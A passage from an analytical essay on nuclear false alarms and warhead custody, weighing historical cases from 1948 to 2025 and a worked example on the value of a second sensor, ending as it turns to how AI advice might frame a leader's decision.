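Blair and Podvig disagree mainly about what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had wrongly reported an attack. The superiors would also have seen that the radars showed no missiles, which favours Podvig's view. But they might not have waited for the radars if they believed an attack was likely. Petrov was some steps removed from any decision to authorise a launch, and nobody can show that a wrong report would have led to one.

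Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would involve many missiles, also has a weakness. A strike meant only to kill the Soviet leadership might have used few, and fear of such a strike had led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Petrov was right that the alarm, which sunlight had triggered, was false, but an officer who always followed his reasoning would also dismiss a real attack if it was small.

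### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, radar crews in northern Russia saw a rocket rising near the Norwegian coast. They knew that an American submarine in those waters could hit Moscow within about 15 minutes, so they alerted their superiors. The warning reached Yeltsin, who spoke to his advisers by telephone while holding the electronic briefcase he could use to authorise a launch. When the rocket's stages separated, it looked as though there might be several missiles. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel open their 1997 article on hair-trigger alert with this episode.

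After about eight minutes, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. By the same account, only a few minutes remained before the deadline for a response. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

If this account is right, 1995 came closer to an authorisation than any of the other alarms, because the warning reached the head of state and the launch equipment was ready for use. Podvig doubts that the danger was so great. Yeltsin could have given an order through the briefcase, but that does not show he was considering one, and there was no political crisis to make an American attack likely. A single rocket was also weak evidence of an attack, as Petrov's reasoning had suggested. However, a planner might expect an attack on the command system to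 begin with a single missile. Blair and his colleagues were campaigning to take missiles off alert, and Yeltsin's conversation is known only through later reports. The account of those eight minutes is therefore better evidence of how the warning travelled than of how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

The Russian radar had detected a real rocket, and a satellite would have correctly reported the launch too. The crews needed time to follow the rocket's path to tell whether it was a threat. A telephone call to Norway could also have answered that question.

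### What a second sensor is worth

The benefit of waiting for another sensor depends on how rare attacks are and on whether the sensors can make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a day without one. Over ten million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

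The table adds a second sensor of the same quality as the first. In the rows with a shared fault, it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms.

| What the sensors show | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gives an alarm, second not yet known | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Independent second sensor agrees | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Second sensor agrees, shared fault | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |
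| Independent second sensor sees nothing | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% |
| Second sensor sees nothing, shared fault | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

When sensors share a fault, their agreement is very weak evidence of an attack, but disagreement between them is still good evidence of a false alarm. This helps to explain how officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Faults in NORAD's equipment sent false warnings to several command posts at once, so more screens showing missiles did not make an attack much more likely. Officers learned far more from the satellites and radars that showed nothing. Keeping the readings separate, as Hays recommends, would let officers see this kind of disagreement.

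In 1980, not every command post could check every warning directly against sensor data. Data from the satellites and the main submarine-warning radars went straight to all four command posts, but data from the radars watching for land-based missiles went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its controllers could check the satellite data directly, but not the data from those radars.

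The illustrative false-alarm rate is probably too low for the period. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of them caused by an attack. That is six or seven per 1,000 days. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, only 1 or 2 per cent of alarms serious enough for such a conference would be real.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100 on a given day. A single alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time, so a leader would have good reason to believe it. If he waited and an independent second sensor saw nothing, the chance of an attack would fall to about 9 per cent. Waiting could therefore change his decision, although a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear attack would still be terrifying.

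Waiting for both sensors to agree also has disadvantages. In the example, the second sensor misses 10 of the 990 attacks that the first detects, so a leader who insisted on agreement would not launch before those 10 attacks landed. In the other 980, he would lose the minutes the second sensor took to detect the attack. The calculation does not estimate the harm from that delay, because it depends on whether his weapons and command system could survive. It also does not cover cases like the Norwegian rocket, where both sensors would correctly detect something harmless.

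### Alarms that ended well

None of the five alarms led to a nuclear war, but this is a poor measure of how well waiting works. A false alarm that had started a war would be recorded as a war, if it was recorded at all, and not as a near miss. Even if the five were a random sample, they would be too few to show that waiting is reliable. A system that failed on 45 per cent of alarms would still get through five without a failure about once in 20 tries.

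Hart and Goldwater provide a sample of incidents that were not selected for being dramatic. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 missile display conferences, the lowest level of call, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None led to a conference with the president. This is more reassuring than five famous stories, but even if each conference had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly escalating, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 147 did. The figures cover only the United States, over 18 months in which it had no direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, though hardly anyone knew about them for many years.

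Secrecy limits which alarms people can study. American agencies have declassified far more than Russian ones, and Petrov's story came out partly because he was willing to tell it. Officials who dismiss many false alarms may also become careless. Marshall Shulman, who advised the American secretary of state on Soviet policy, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

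The five cases also do not show that anyone would have launched without the wait. In most of them, several people would still have had to make further mistakes. None of the alarms took days to expose. Officers dismissed the American ones in minutes, and the Norwegian rocket alarm lasted about eight minutes. The cases therefore support checking the sensors, or waiting for impact, more directly than storing warheads weeks away from their missiles. A supporter of slower custody could reply that those who could launch quickly happened to have good evidence against each alarm, and that physical delay is meant for alarms where they lack such evidence.

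The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the five cases involved an attack, so waiting could not have been the wrong choice. Learning what harm delay can do would also require cases in which the missiles were real. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who had handled false data so well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An enemy who knew how the crews had reasoned might deliberately send them contradictory numbers, so that they spent the first minutes of an attack looking for a fault.

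Odom, who had listened to two of these alarms at night, wanted the president to be able to wait but doubted that the existing system allowed it. A few days after the June alarms, he warned Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the leadership might not survive a Soviet strike on the command system. He recommended the first serious programme since the 1950s to protect that system, so that a president could absorb a very large attack and respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

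## Whether slow or unclear custody calmed past crises

Officers recognised the false alarms of 1960 to 1995 as false within minutes, so those episodes are weak evidence about weapons that take hours or days to prepare. Political crises last longer, and in several of them a nuclear state kept its warheads apart from its missiles or aircraft, or its officials were unsure who could order the use of nuclear weapons.

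Custody can be slow, unclear or both. It is slow if a state needs a long time to make a stored or locked weapon ready to fire. It is unclear if people doubt who holds the weapons, who may authorise their use or how ready they are. A state has slow but clear custody if one agency keeps every bomb in a locked depot and answers to one leader. In August 1991 the Soviet Union had missiles ready to fire, but custody was unclear because its president was under house arrest.

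It also matters who is in doubt. Ambiguity at home means that a country's own officers do not know whose order to obey, or that two institutions each believe they have final authority. A rival can be in doubt even when the officers are not, and some governments deliberately encourage that doubt.

### American civilian custody, 1946 to 1960

The first US arrangement for custody of nuclear weapons was slow and clear. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave peacetime custody of all nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could transfer them to the armed forces. Feaver's history of civilian control, *Guarding the guardians*, traces assertive control in America to this law.

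The first crisis under the Act came in the summer of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. The defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody of the bombs, and Truman refused. A trained team then needed about two days to assemble a bomb. This delay put the United States at little risk, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until the following year and could not have destroyed the American ones in the meantime. Truman did send B-29 bombers to Britain without atomic bombs, but he did not tell Moscow they carried none. The American government knew who had custody of the bombs, but the threat was ambiguous to the Soviet Union. The blockade lasted until May 1949, so neither the clear custody nor the ambiguous threat ended the crisis quickly.

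Over the next twelve years the commission lost custody of nearly all of the stockpile. In 1961 Belk forwarded the commission's own short history of this to the White House, complaining in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* that it made a poor case for civilian custody. In August 1950, early in the Korean War, Truman let the military move bomb casings to Britain. The fissile cores stayed in the United States, and the bombs could not be used until the cores were flown over. In April 1951 he gave the military a small number of complete weapons, which went to Guam. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, regarded this as ending the commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.

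Eisenhower went much further, authorising in June 1953 the transfer of enough cores to match the casings already in military hands. By October 1954 the Pentagon's requests would have given it about 45 per cent of the stockpile. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) uses the heading "Split Custody" for 1955 to 1957, when the commission formally kept custody of the most powerful weapons sent to bases. This division meant less than it appeared to, because from June 1956 the commission's "custodians" at the bases could be military officers, and crews could load complete bombs into their aircraft.

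A separate agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense covered emergencies. From the summer of 1956, certain senior commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, could declare a "defense emergency" and take the commission's remaining weapons. They had to report the transfer to the president immediately but did not need to ask him first. In February 1960 Eisenhower approved a revised version that reserved such transfers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them. By then the commission would soon hold less than a tenth of the stockpile.

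The commission lost custody because the Pentagon argued that it needed complete weapons at hand to be ready, and the presidents mostly agreed, not because separate storage had failed in a crisis. The commission worried about an accidental explosion and wanted crews to train with dummy weapons, but in November 1960 Eisenhower let the military use real ones in exercises. The time needed for activation fell from days to minutes. The president's formal authority over the weapons' use hardly changed, but a second institution no longer had to hand over the bomb before anyone could use it against his orders.

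### American weapons in allied hands

American custody was weakest in Europe. By 1960 the United States had fitted nuclear weapons to its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. American law still required American custody, so a few American custodians stood beside weapons that foreign crews would fire.

Late that year members of Congress inspected more than fifteen sites in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Gizmodo, Agnew recalled years later that he had found armed West German aircraft watched by an American guard. He advised the guard, if he ever became worried, to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". In February 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent Kennedy its findings. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, described the custody system as "fictional" and drew attention to the Jupiter missile bases in Italy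 and Turkey.

The Berlin crisis of that summer made the matter more urgent. A task force under General Earle Partridge reviewed the weapons in Europe and, according to an account reposted by OpEdNews, thought the safeguards on weapons in American hands were adequate. It recommended further steps to stop anyone seizing the weapons assigned to allies. Commanders already had orders not to fire, or make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American headquarters in Europe. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on security.

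The fullest description is in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (April 1962), in which a State Department observer, apparently an official named Pender, reported on two weeks of visits to allied bases. At the Jupiter sites, the missiles stood upright with their warheads attached and their targets set, and crews could launch them within 15 minutes. An American officer in the launching van wore the keys for fuelling the missiles, while an officer of the host country kept a separate firing key in a safe. One American usually walked around the missiles to keep the warheads under "surveillance". He carried a pistol for his own protection, and allied troops controlled the gate.

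Pender concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons, and that Washington had no real plan to prevent it. Under the lawyers' definition of custody, an outsider would have to use force to get at a weapon, but a determined crew would have needed very little. It could have pushed the American officer aside and connected the firing circuit by hand, though this would have taken longer. The Americans could not reach the warheads without allied help, because the allies operated the equipment that lowered the missile. Removing all the warheads from one country's Jupiters and getting them into the air would have taken 45 hours. The quickest ways to stop a launch were to shoot holes in a missile so that the fuel ran out, or to throw a grenade into the launching van.

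Some allied weapons were further from launch. At Volkel in the Netherlands, officers told NATO's commander in March 1961 that one squadron would need five and a half hours to get 18 aircraft airborne if given no warning, while a conventional squadron needed three and a quarter. The first squadron's description is censored in *General Norstad's Visit to Volkel Air Force Base* (1961), but the squadron was presumably the nuclear one. The alliance therefore had both weapons that were slow to launch and weapons that were quick to launch under the same doubtful custody.

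This ambiguity was internal, and Washington had hidden it from the Soviets. Pender pointed out that an American diplomatic note to the Soviet Union about two years earlier had called US custody "exclusive", a description he found hard to justify. A Soviet planner who believed the note would have underestimated how many people could start a nuclear war, while one who did not believe it had reason to fear West German or Turkish officers as well as American ones. Pender also doubted NATO's plan for a "pause" before nuclear use, since he expected a commander facing defeat to use every weapon he had.

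### The locks that followed

Congress had been interested in a technical remedy since 1960. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, Holifield told NATO's commander that the committee had asked Agnew and another weapons scientist, John Foster, to look into a coded lock. The lock became the permissive action link (PAL).

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). About five weeks earlier, officials had told Congress that he had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). The locks were thus partly a way to spread the weapons more widely without giving up control of them.

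His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty.

- Stop one disturbed individual, which existing rules already did in part.
- Satisfy the law and the politicians that the United States had control.
- Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
- Keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. This would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get round the lock, which engineers had not yet developed.

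Wiesner thought the available equipment would at least deter the third danger. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some older bombs would have an ordinary combination lock over a socket, with the arming plug kept in a safe that could destroy its contents. He had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon for troops near the front.

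The lock let the government choose how long it would take to fire a weapon. If a distant headquarters held the number that opened the lock, no one could fire until it arrived. When speed mattered, the American custodian in the field could hold the number, leaving the weapon as ready as it had been without the lock. This is an advantage over separate storage, because a message travels faster than a lorry, but it also means a worried leader can remove the delay without anyone outside noticing.

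Installation took longer than in some popular accounts, where it is finished by September 1962. Wiesner estimated that the smallest version of the programme would be finished in June 1963, and the version Kennedy chose, at a cost of about $23 million, in August 1964. The programme was still under way in March 1963, the date of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

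Strategic weapons in the United States got locks later. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether the silo-based missiles should have them, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Blair later claimed that after the missiles got coded locks, Strategic Air Command kept every code at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that the real codes would not arrive in time. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the locks caused no delay and would not have stopped anyone who knew that the codes were all zeros.

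### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to invade, and after 13 days Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home.

The Soviet force stored the missiles' warheads in separate depots, the main one near Bejucal, south of Havana. Crews would have needed several hours to drive the warheads to the launch sites, fit them and fuel the missiles. The Americans did not know about this arrangement, so it did not reassure Kennedy, and the crisis is a weak test of slow custody. During the crisis, US intelligence agencies never confirmed that any warheads had reached Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers planned on the assumption that the missiles could soon be ready. The storage may have given Khrushchev time to change his mind.

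Later Soviet accounts describe the local commander, General Issa Pliyev, moving some warheads closer to their launchers on the night of 26 October. The move did not cause the alarm that defenders of prompt readiness would expect, because the Americans did not recognise it. Their aircraft were photographing Cuba daily, and analysts had seen the Bejucal depot without recognising it as a warhead store. If an analyst had understood what the lorries were carrying, Kennedy would have been under much greater pressure to attack at once.

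The Soviet force also had about a hundred tactical warheads, for cruise missiles, bombers and short-range Luna rockets. Americans had seen a Luna launcher but did not learn until decades later that nuclear warheads for it were in Cuba. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Pliyev was at first allowed to use the Lunas against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Historians have questioned this, because the defence minister apparently never signed the written order. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to fight without nuclear weapons, and five days later it explicitly forbade him to use them without its approval. These weapons apparently had no coded locks, so the main safeguard against unauthorised use was Pliyev's willingness to obey.

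Here the rival's uncertainty made the crisis more dangerous. Tactical warheads might have deterred an American invasion if Kennedy had known of them. Because he did not, his commanders planned to land troops within range of nuclear weapons they had not allowed for. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders were also secret, so they could not deter a rival either.

At sea, the warheads were not kept separately. Each of four Soviet submarines near Cuba carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October American destroyers, unaware of the torpedo, dropped small explosive charges to force one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer in the crew, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo prepared. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to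 calm Savitsky. Other veterans dispute parts of this account, including how seriously Savitsky meant the order. The crew formally needed permission from Moscow but had great difficulty reaching it. They already had custody of the torpedo and could activate it quickly, and authorisation depended in practice on a few tired men who could not find out what was happening on the surface.

Kennedy was worried about his own missiles too. On 22 October he had the Joint Chiefs send new orders to the Americans guarding the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy. Nobody was to fire the missiles without his specific authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked the sites, and the custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without it. An official objected that standing orders already covered this, but Kennedy wanted to be certain the men had understood.

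His concern seems justified by what Pender had found six months earlier. The custodians had few means of carrying out the order except rifles, grenades and the keys they wore. On Wiesner's timetable, the Jupiters would not have coded locks before the following summer. Kennedy had tried to reduce ambiguity on the American side with a message because the locks were still on order. Moscow did not hear of the instruction and still faced 15 missiles in Turkey that could launch within 15 minutes. Kennedy settled that problem by secretly promising to remove them. According to the Department of Defense's chronology, the last Jupiters were gone from Europe by June 1963, when the first locks would have been ready.

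### Israel, October 1973

Israel's nuclear weapons were slow to activate in October 1973, if the common reconstruction is right. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The next afternoon the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, returned from the front convinced that the country's survival was in doubt, and he wanted to begin activating the weapons.

*Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) contains testimony about what followed from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Yisrael Galili, one of the ministers closest to the prime minister, Golda Meir. By Azaryahu's account, a formal meeting ended at 4:20 p.m. and the note-taker left. Dayan then proposed that Shalheveth Freier, the head of the nuclear agency, begin preparing a nuclear "demonstration" so that it could be ready about half a day sooner if the government needed it later. Galili and another minister, Yigal Allon, objected,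 and Meir refused. Freier never gave the briefing he had come to deliver.

Cohen has to guess at most of the arrangements behind this. He supposes Israel had ten to twenty bombs and kept their cores in a separate facility run by the civilian nuclear agency. Assembling one safely would have taken a small team half a day or more. Azaryahu mentioned a "double key", under which the prime minister and the defence minister both had to approve, but Cohen does not know how detailed the rules were. He thinks the demonstration would probably have been an explosion high above an empty area of Egypt or Syria, timed so people in the capitals could see it.

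On this account, Dayan asked early because preparation took time. With a bomb ready to load, he could have waited until the front collapsed. Critics of slow custody describe this pressure to begin early. But the delay also meant that he had to seek approval, which others could refuse, well before any question of firing arose. Requiring a second person's approval helped because Meir disagreed with him and refused. Israel won the war with conventional weapons.

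The evidence for this story is thinner than its fame suggests. Cohen calls Azaryahu an eyewitness, but Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, points out that Azaryahu was not in the room and heard about the meeting from Galili afterwards. Azaryahu was 90 when Cohen filmed him in January 2008, and he could not date the meeting. Cohen had put it on 9 October in an earlier book and worked out the new date, 7 October, himself. Raz finds support for the new date in the published recollections of General Haim Bar-Lev, who said Meir told him that Sunday that Dayan wanted to retreat and, if that did not help, to use "non-conventional means". If Dayan spoke on 7 October, he was reacting to the first shock of the war and not to the failed Israeli counterattack of 8 October.

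More dramatic accounts conflict with this one. *Time* magazine reported in 1976 that Meir had ordered the arming of 13 bombs. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that her cabinet agreed on 8 October to arm the weapons and used this to pressure the United States into airlifting supplies. Freier denied Hersh's account, as did Yuval Ne'eman, who had been Dayan's liaison with Washington on strategic matters. Neither *Time* nor Hersh named a source who could confirm the decision.

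Accounts of Israel's Jericho missiles are harder to reconcile. William Quandt, who worked on the White House staff in 1973, has said that American intelligence detected them going on alert in the first days of the war. In a 2013 study, Cohen and four other researchers accepted this and judged that officials "possibly at a level below the Prime Minister" had raised the weapons' readiness. Raz rejects Quandt's account. Henry Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, said they had never heard of such an alert, James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, did not recall one, and the researchers found no document. Raz thinks Quandt confused it with an event around 17 October, when an American satellite spotted Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt. The Israeli chief of staff responded by deploying a Jericho battery and ordering his men not to camouflage it, so that Soviet satellites would see it. Ynet's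 *Dayan to Golda* reports that Israel took minor steps involving its nuclear weapons during the war, which would fit either account.

The five researchers' account would mean that somebody raised readiness after Meir had refused Dayan, or without asking her, and that custody was unclear inside Israel. In Raz's account, the ambiguity was deliberate and aimed at Egypt, which had to guess what the visible missiles carried. Neither account includes evidence that Egypt or Syria changed its plans. In a 1995 interview that Raz quotes, Azaryahu said that both countries had been sure Israel had nuclear weapons and had gone to war anyway.

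### Washington in 1974 and 1981

Authority was twice unclear in Washington while the weapons stayed ready. In August 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind. He later said he had told senior officers to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. No written instruction has been found, and he had no legal power to add such a step. If officers had received a valid order from Nixon and a contrary one from Schlesinger, they would have had to choose between them. The Soviet government seems to have known nothing about this.

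On 30 March 1981 a gunman wounded President Reagan. While surgeons operated on him, the vice president was on an aircraft with poor communications, and FBI agents had taken Reagan's authentication card away with his clothes. Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced on television that he was in control at the White House, although the vice president and two leaders of Congress were ahead of him in the line of succession. He also argued with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had told bomber crews to be ready to take off sooner. This time the Soviet leaders could watch some of the confusion as it happened.

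No warning of an attack arrived during either episode, so neither tested control of the weapons. In 1974 the ambiguity might have prevented an irrational launch, but it also risked delaying a justified one. In 1981 the ambiguity offered no such protection, because nobody had planned it and those involved were competing to act.

### The Soviet coup, August 1991

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 is the clearest case of a crisis in which it was uncertain who had authority over an arsenal that could be launched quickly. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that prosecutors took from the officers who carried Gorbachev's launch equipment. On 18 August, Gorbachev was on holiday in the Crimea, and three of the officers were on duty about 100 metres from his house. At 4:32 p.m. all their main communications failed. A general who had joined the plot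 told the senior officer that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the officers responsible for the equipment, heard the next morning that a rockslide had damaged the cable. By then he had also heard radio reports of the coup. His superiors ordered the equipment back to Moscow, and it left that evening with its memory erased. For about three days the Soviet president could not have authorised the use of nuclear weapons.

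Sources disagree about who could have done so. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had terminals. Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, told The Moscow Times that each of the three men could use his codes to authorise a nuclear strike. Blair and colleagues took the same view. But Boldyrev testified that the whole system stopped working without the president's terminal. Tsypkin, drawing on Yarynich, adds that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two terminals once Gorbachev's had gone. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes.

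Tsypkin also cites the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission, who said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. These statements may be compatible. The briefcases send an authorisation, so switching them off would have stopped a politician from giving a normal order, but not necessarily the General Staff from reaching the missiles by another route. On this reading, the plotters could not have used the official procedure, but the country could still have retaliated.

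The officers' doubts seem to have made the weapons safer. Under the rules, the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, should have received a terminal as Gorbachev's nominal successor, but there is no evidence that he did. Tsypkin reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted the coup would succeed and agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. They had good reason to wait, since Gorbachev might return, as he did, and punish them. More convincing plotters might have met less resistance.

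Doubt about whose judgement counted protected the world against a deliberate order from the plotters, but it would have made a false alarm harder to handle. If a radar crew had reported a rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995 during those three days, officers would have had to settle that question while the time to respond was running out.

Washington knew little at the time. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted experts who thought the Soviet command system had been at risk. It then had to correct its description of Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup, which nobody had established. Tsypkin, writing thirteen years later, counts him as one. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Senator Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured. The Los Angeles Times reported later that month that American concern had peaked with reports that the plotters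 had seized Gorbachev's launch instructions. Two days after that report, President Bush took the bombers and some missiles off alert. Relations were good, so Washington responded to the ambiguity by trying to make both arsenals safer. The same news might have led to a very different response in 1962.

### Kargil in 1999 and the meeting of May 2025

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought for weeks to remove them. Pakistan had not yet set up its National Command Authority, the committee of civilian and military leaders that now controls its nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced the committee in February 2000.

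The most serious nuclear claim comes from Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton. He wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had found signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Clinton asked the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whether he knew what his military was doing when they met in Washington on 4 July 1999. In Riedel's account, Sharif seemed surprised and denied ordering the preparations. Pervez Musharraf, then the army chief, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not operational at the time. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported that India had also brought some weapons closer to readiness.

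If Riedel was right, Pakistan shows both kinds of ambiguity. Prime Minister Sharif did not know what the army was doing with the weapons, and foreigners saw enough to be frightened but could not tell what it meant. Clinton used the information to press Sharif, who agreed that day to a withdrawal. Slow custody may have helped, because slow preparations left signs that Washington could detect and act on. But Pakistan was already losing the heights and had little foreign support, so Sharif had other reasons to give way. If Musharraf was right, American analysts misread ordinary military movements, and a rival could easily do the same. No public document settles which account is correct.

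In May 2025, it was unclear whether Pakistan had called a meeting of its National Command Authority. India had struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and Perry World House notes that the fighting escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, which is rare between nuclear powers. Early on 10 May, after strikes on air bases, including one near the capital, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the Authority. Hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that no meeting had taken place and none was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

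No public evidence shows that Pakistan moved a warhead. By most outside estimates, it stores its weapons in parts, so a meeting could have been an early step towards assembly, a discussion of conventional options or only a message. The announcement and the denial together gave Pakistan some advantage, because foreign governments heard that the nuclear committee might convene and Pakistan could still say that it had made no threat. The ambiguity may also have been accidental, if the two offices had failed to coordinate. American officials were already telephoning both sides, and both had reasons to stop fighting, so nobody can isolate the effect of the announced meeting, which may never have happened. Because a signal of this kind takes little effort, it may also lose its force if Pakistan repeats it.

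### Russian weapons in Belarus

Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first had arrived. Russian officials insist that Moscow keeps control of the weapons and any decision to use them. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, has sometimes spoken as though he would share that decision. Belarusian crews have trained with missiles and aircraft that could carry the weapons.

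This resembles American practice in Europe around 1960, with one country's launchers and another's warheads. The comparison cannot go much further because no outsider has published an inspection like Pender's. Satellite images show what may be a storage site, but not whether warheads are inside, who guards them or whether they have coded locks. NATO planners therefore have to allow for several possibilities, and no crisis has yet shown which they would act on.

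### What so few cases can show

Historians know about these cases because someone talked or a government released its files, and both are more likely after a crisis that ended well. The cases also differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. Kennedy's blockade, Egypt's limited aims and Sharif's isolation affected the outcomes at least as much as the storage of warheads did.

Defenders of prompt readiness mainly predict that a rival will be tempted to strike while a state brings its weapons out of storage. That prediction remains untested. The rival would have to notice the preparations, know where they were taking place and have the means to destroy the weapons. The Soviet Union in 1948 and Egypt in 1973 had no nuclear weapons. The Americans in 1962 had ample means but did not detect the warheads being moved by road. Kargil comes closest to a test, but witnesses disagree about whether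 Pakistan was preparing anything. The absence of a strike in these cases is therefore weak evidence that one would not happen in a future crisis, when satellites and analytical software may detect warheads being moved.

The claim that slowness gives other people a chance to object has somewhat better support. Truman and Meir both refused requests about custody or preparation, long before anyone had to decide about firing. Physical delay helped them because the rules were clear enough that a refusal settled the matter. The evidence on ambiguity is more mixed. Officers who doubted the plotters in 1991 held back, while the Americans who didn't know about the tactical weapons in Cuba planned to invade. The table's last column is a judgement on this evidence, and several entries would change if the disputed accounts were resolved differently.

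| Case | Who held the weapons | Who could authorise use | Time to activate | What the rival knew | Did delay or ambiguity help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | US civilian commission | President | About two days per bomb | Saw bombers, not told they were unarmed | Delay was clear at home and cost little |
| Allied weapons in Europe, about 1960 | Allied crews, with US custodians | President, but allies could have fired | 15 minutes for Jupiters, hours for some aircraft | Told that US custody was exclusive | No, ambiguity at home added risk |
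| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Soviet depots apart from launchers | Moscow | Several hours | Not that warheads had arrived | Perhaps helped Khrushchev, did not reassure Kennedy |
| Tactical weapons and submarines, 1962 | Local commanders and crews | Moscow, with early delegation disputed | Short | Nothing about the warheads | No, ignorance made an invasion more dangerous |
| Jupiters in Turkey, 1962 | Turkish and US personnel | President, by a fresh order | 15 minutes | Saw ready missiles, not the order | The order reduced doubt at home only |
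| Israel, 1973 | Probably the civilian nuclear agency | Prime minister, perhaps with defence minister | Half a day or more, by conjecture | Assumed that Israel had weapons | Delay prompted the request and allowed a refusal |
| Washington, 1974 | US military | President, with an informal check | Minutes | Apparently nothing | Untested |
| Washington, 1981 | US military | Unclear for some hours | Minutes | Saw some of it on television | No sign that it did |
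| Soviet coup, 1991 | Soviet military | Disputed | Minutes | Very little | Doubt restrained officers, but a false alarm would have been harder to handle |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani military, probably in parts | No formal command authority yet | Unknown | US saw possible preparations, which Pakistan denies | Possibly, by alarming Washington |
| Pakistan, May 2025 | Pakistani military, probably in parts | National Command Authority | Unknown | Heard of a meeting, then a denial | Cannot be separated from other pressures |
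| Belarus, since 2023 | Russia, by its own account | Moscow, by its own account | Unknown | Possible storage site | Untested |

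## Whether people still decide when AI frames the choice

In August 1991, several Soviet commanders held back because they doubted the men who might give them orders. A president who receives a machine's assessment of an attack, or its ranked list of responses, would need some reason to doubt it and enough time to act on that doubt. Without both, he would only be approving what the software presented. Researchers have mostly studied how readily people accept a machine's advice separately from what language models advise in a crisis.

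### Trusting a machine too much

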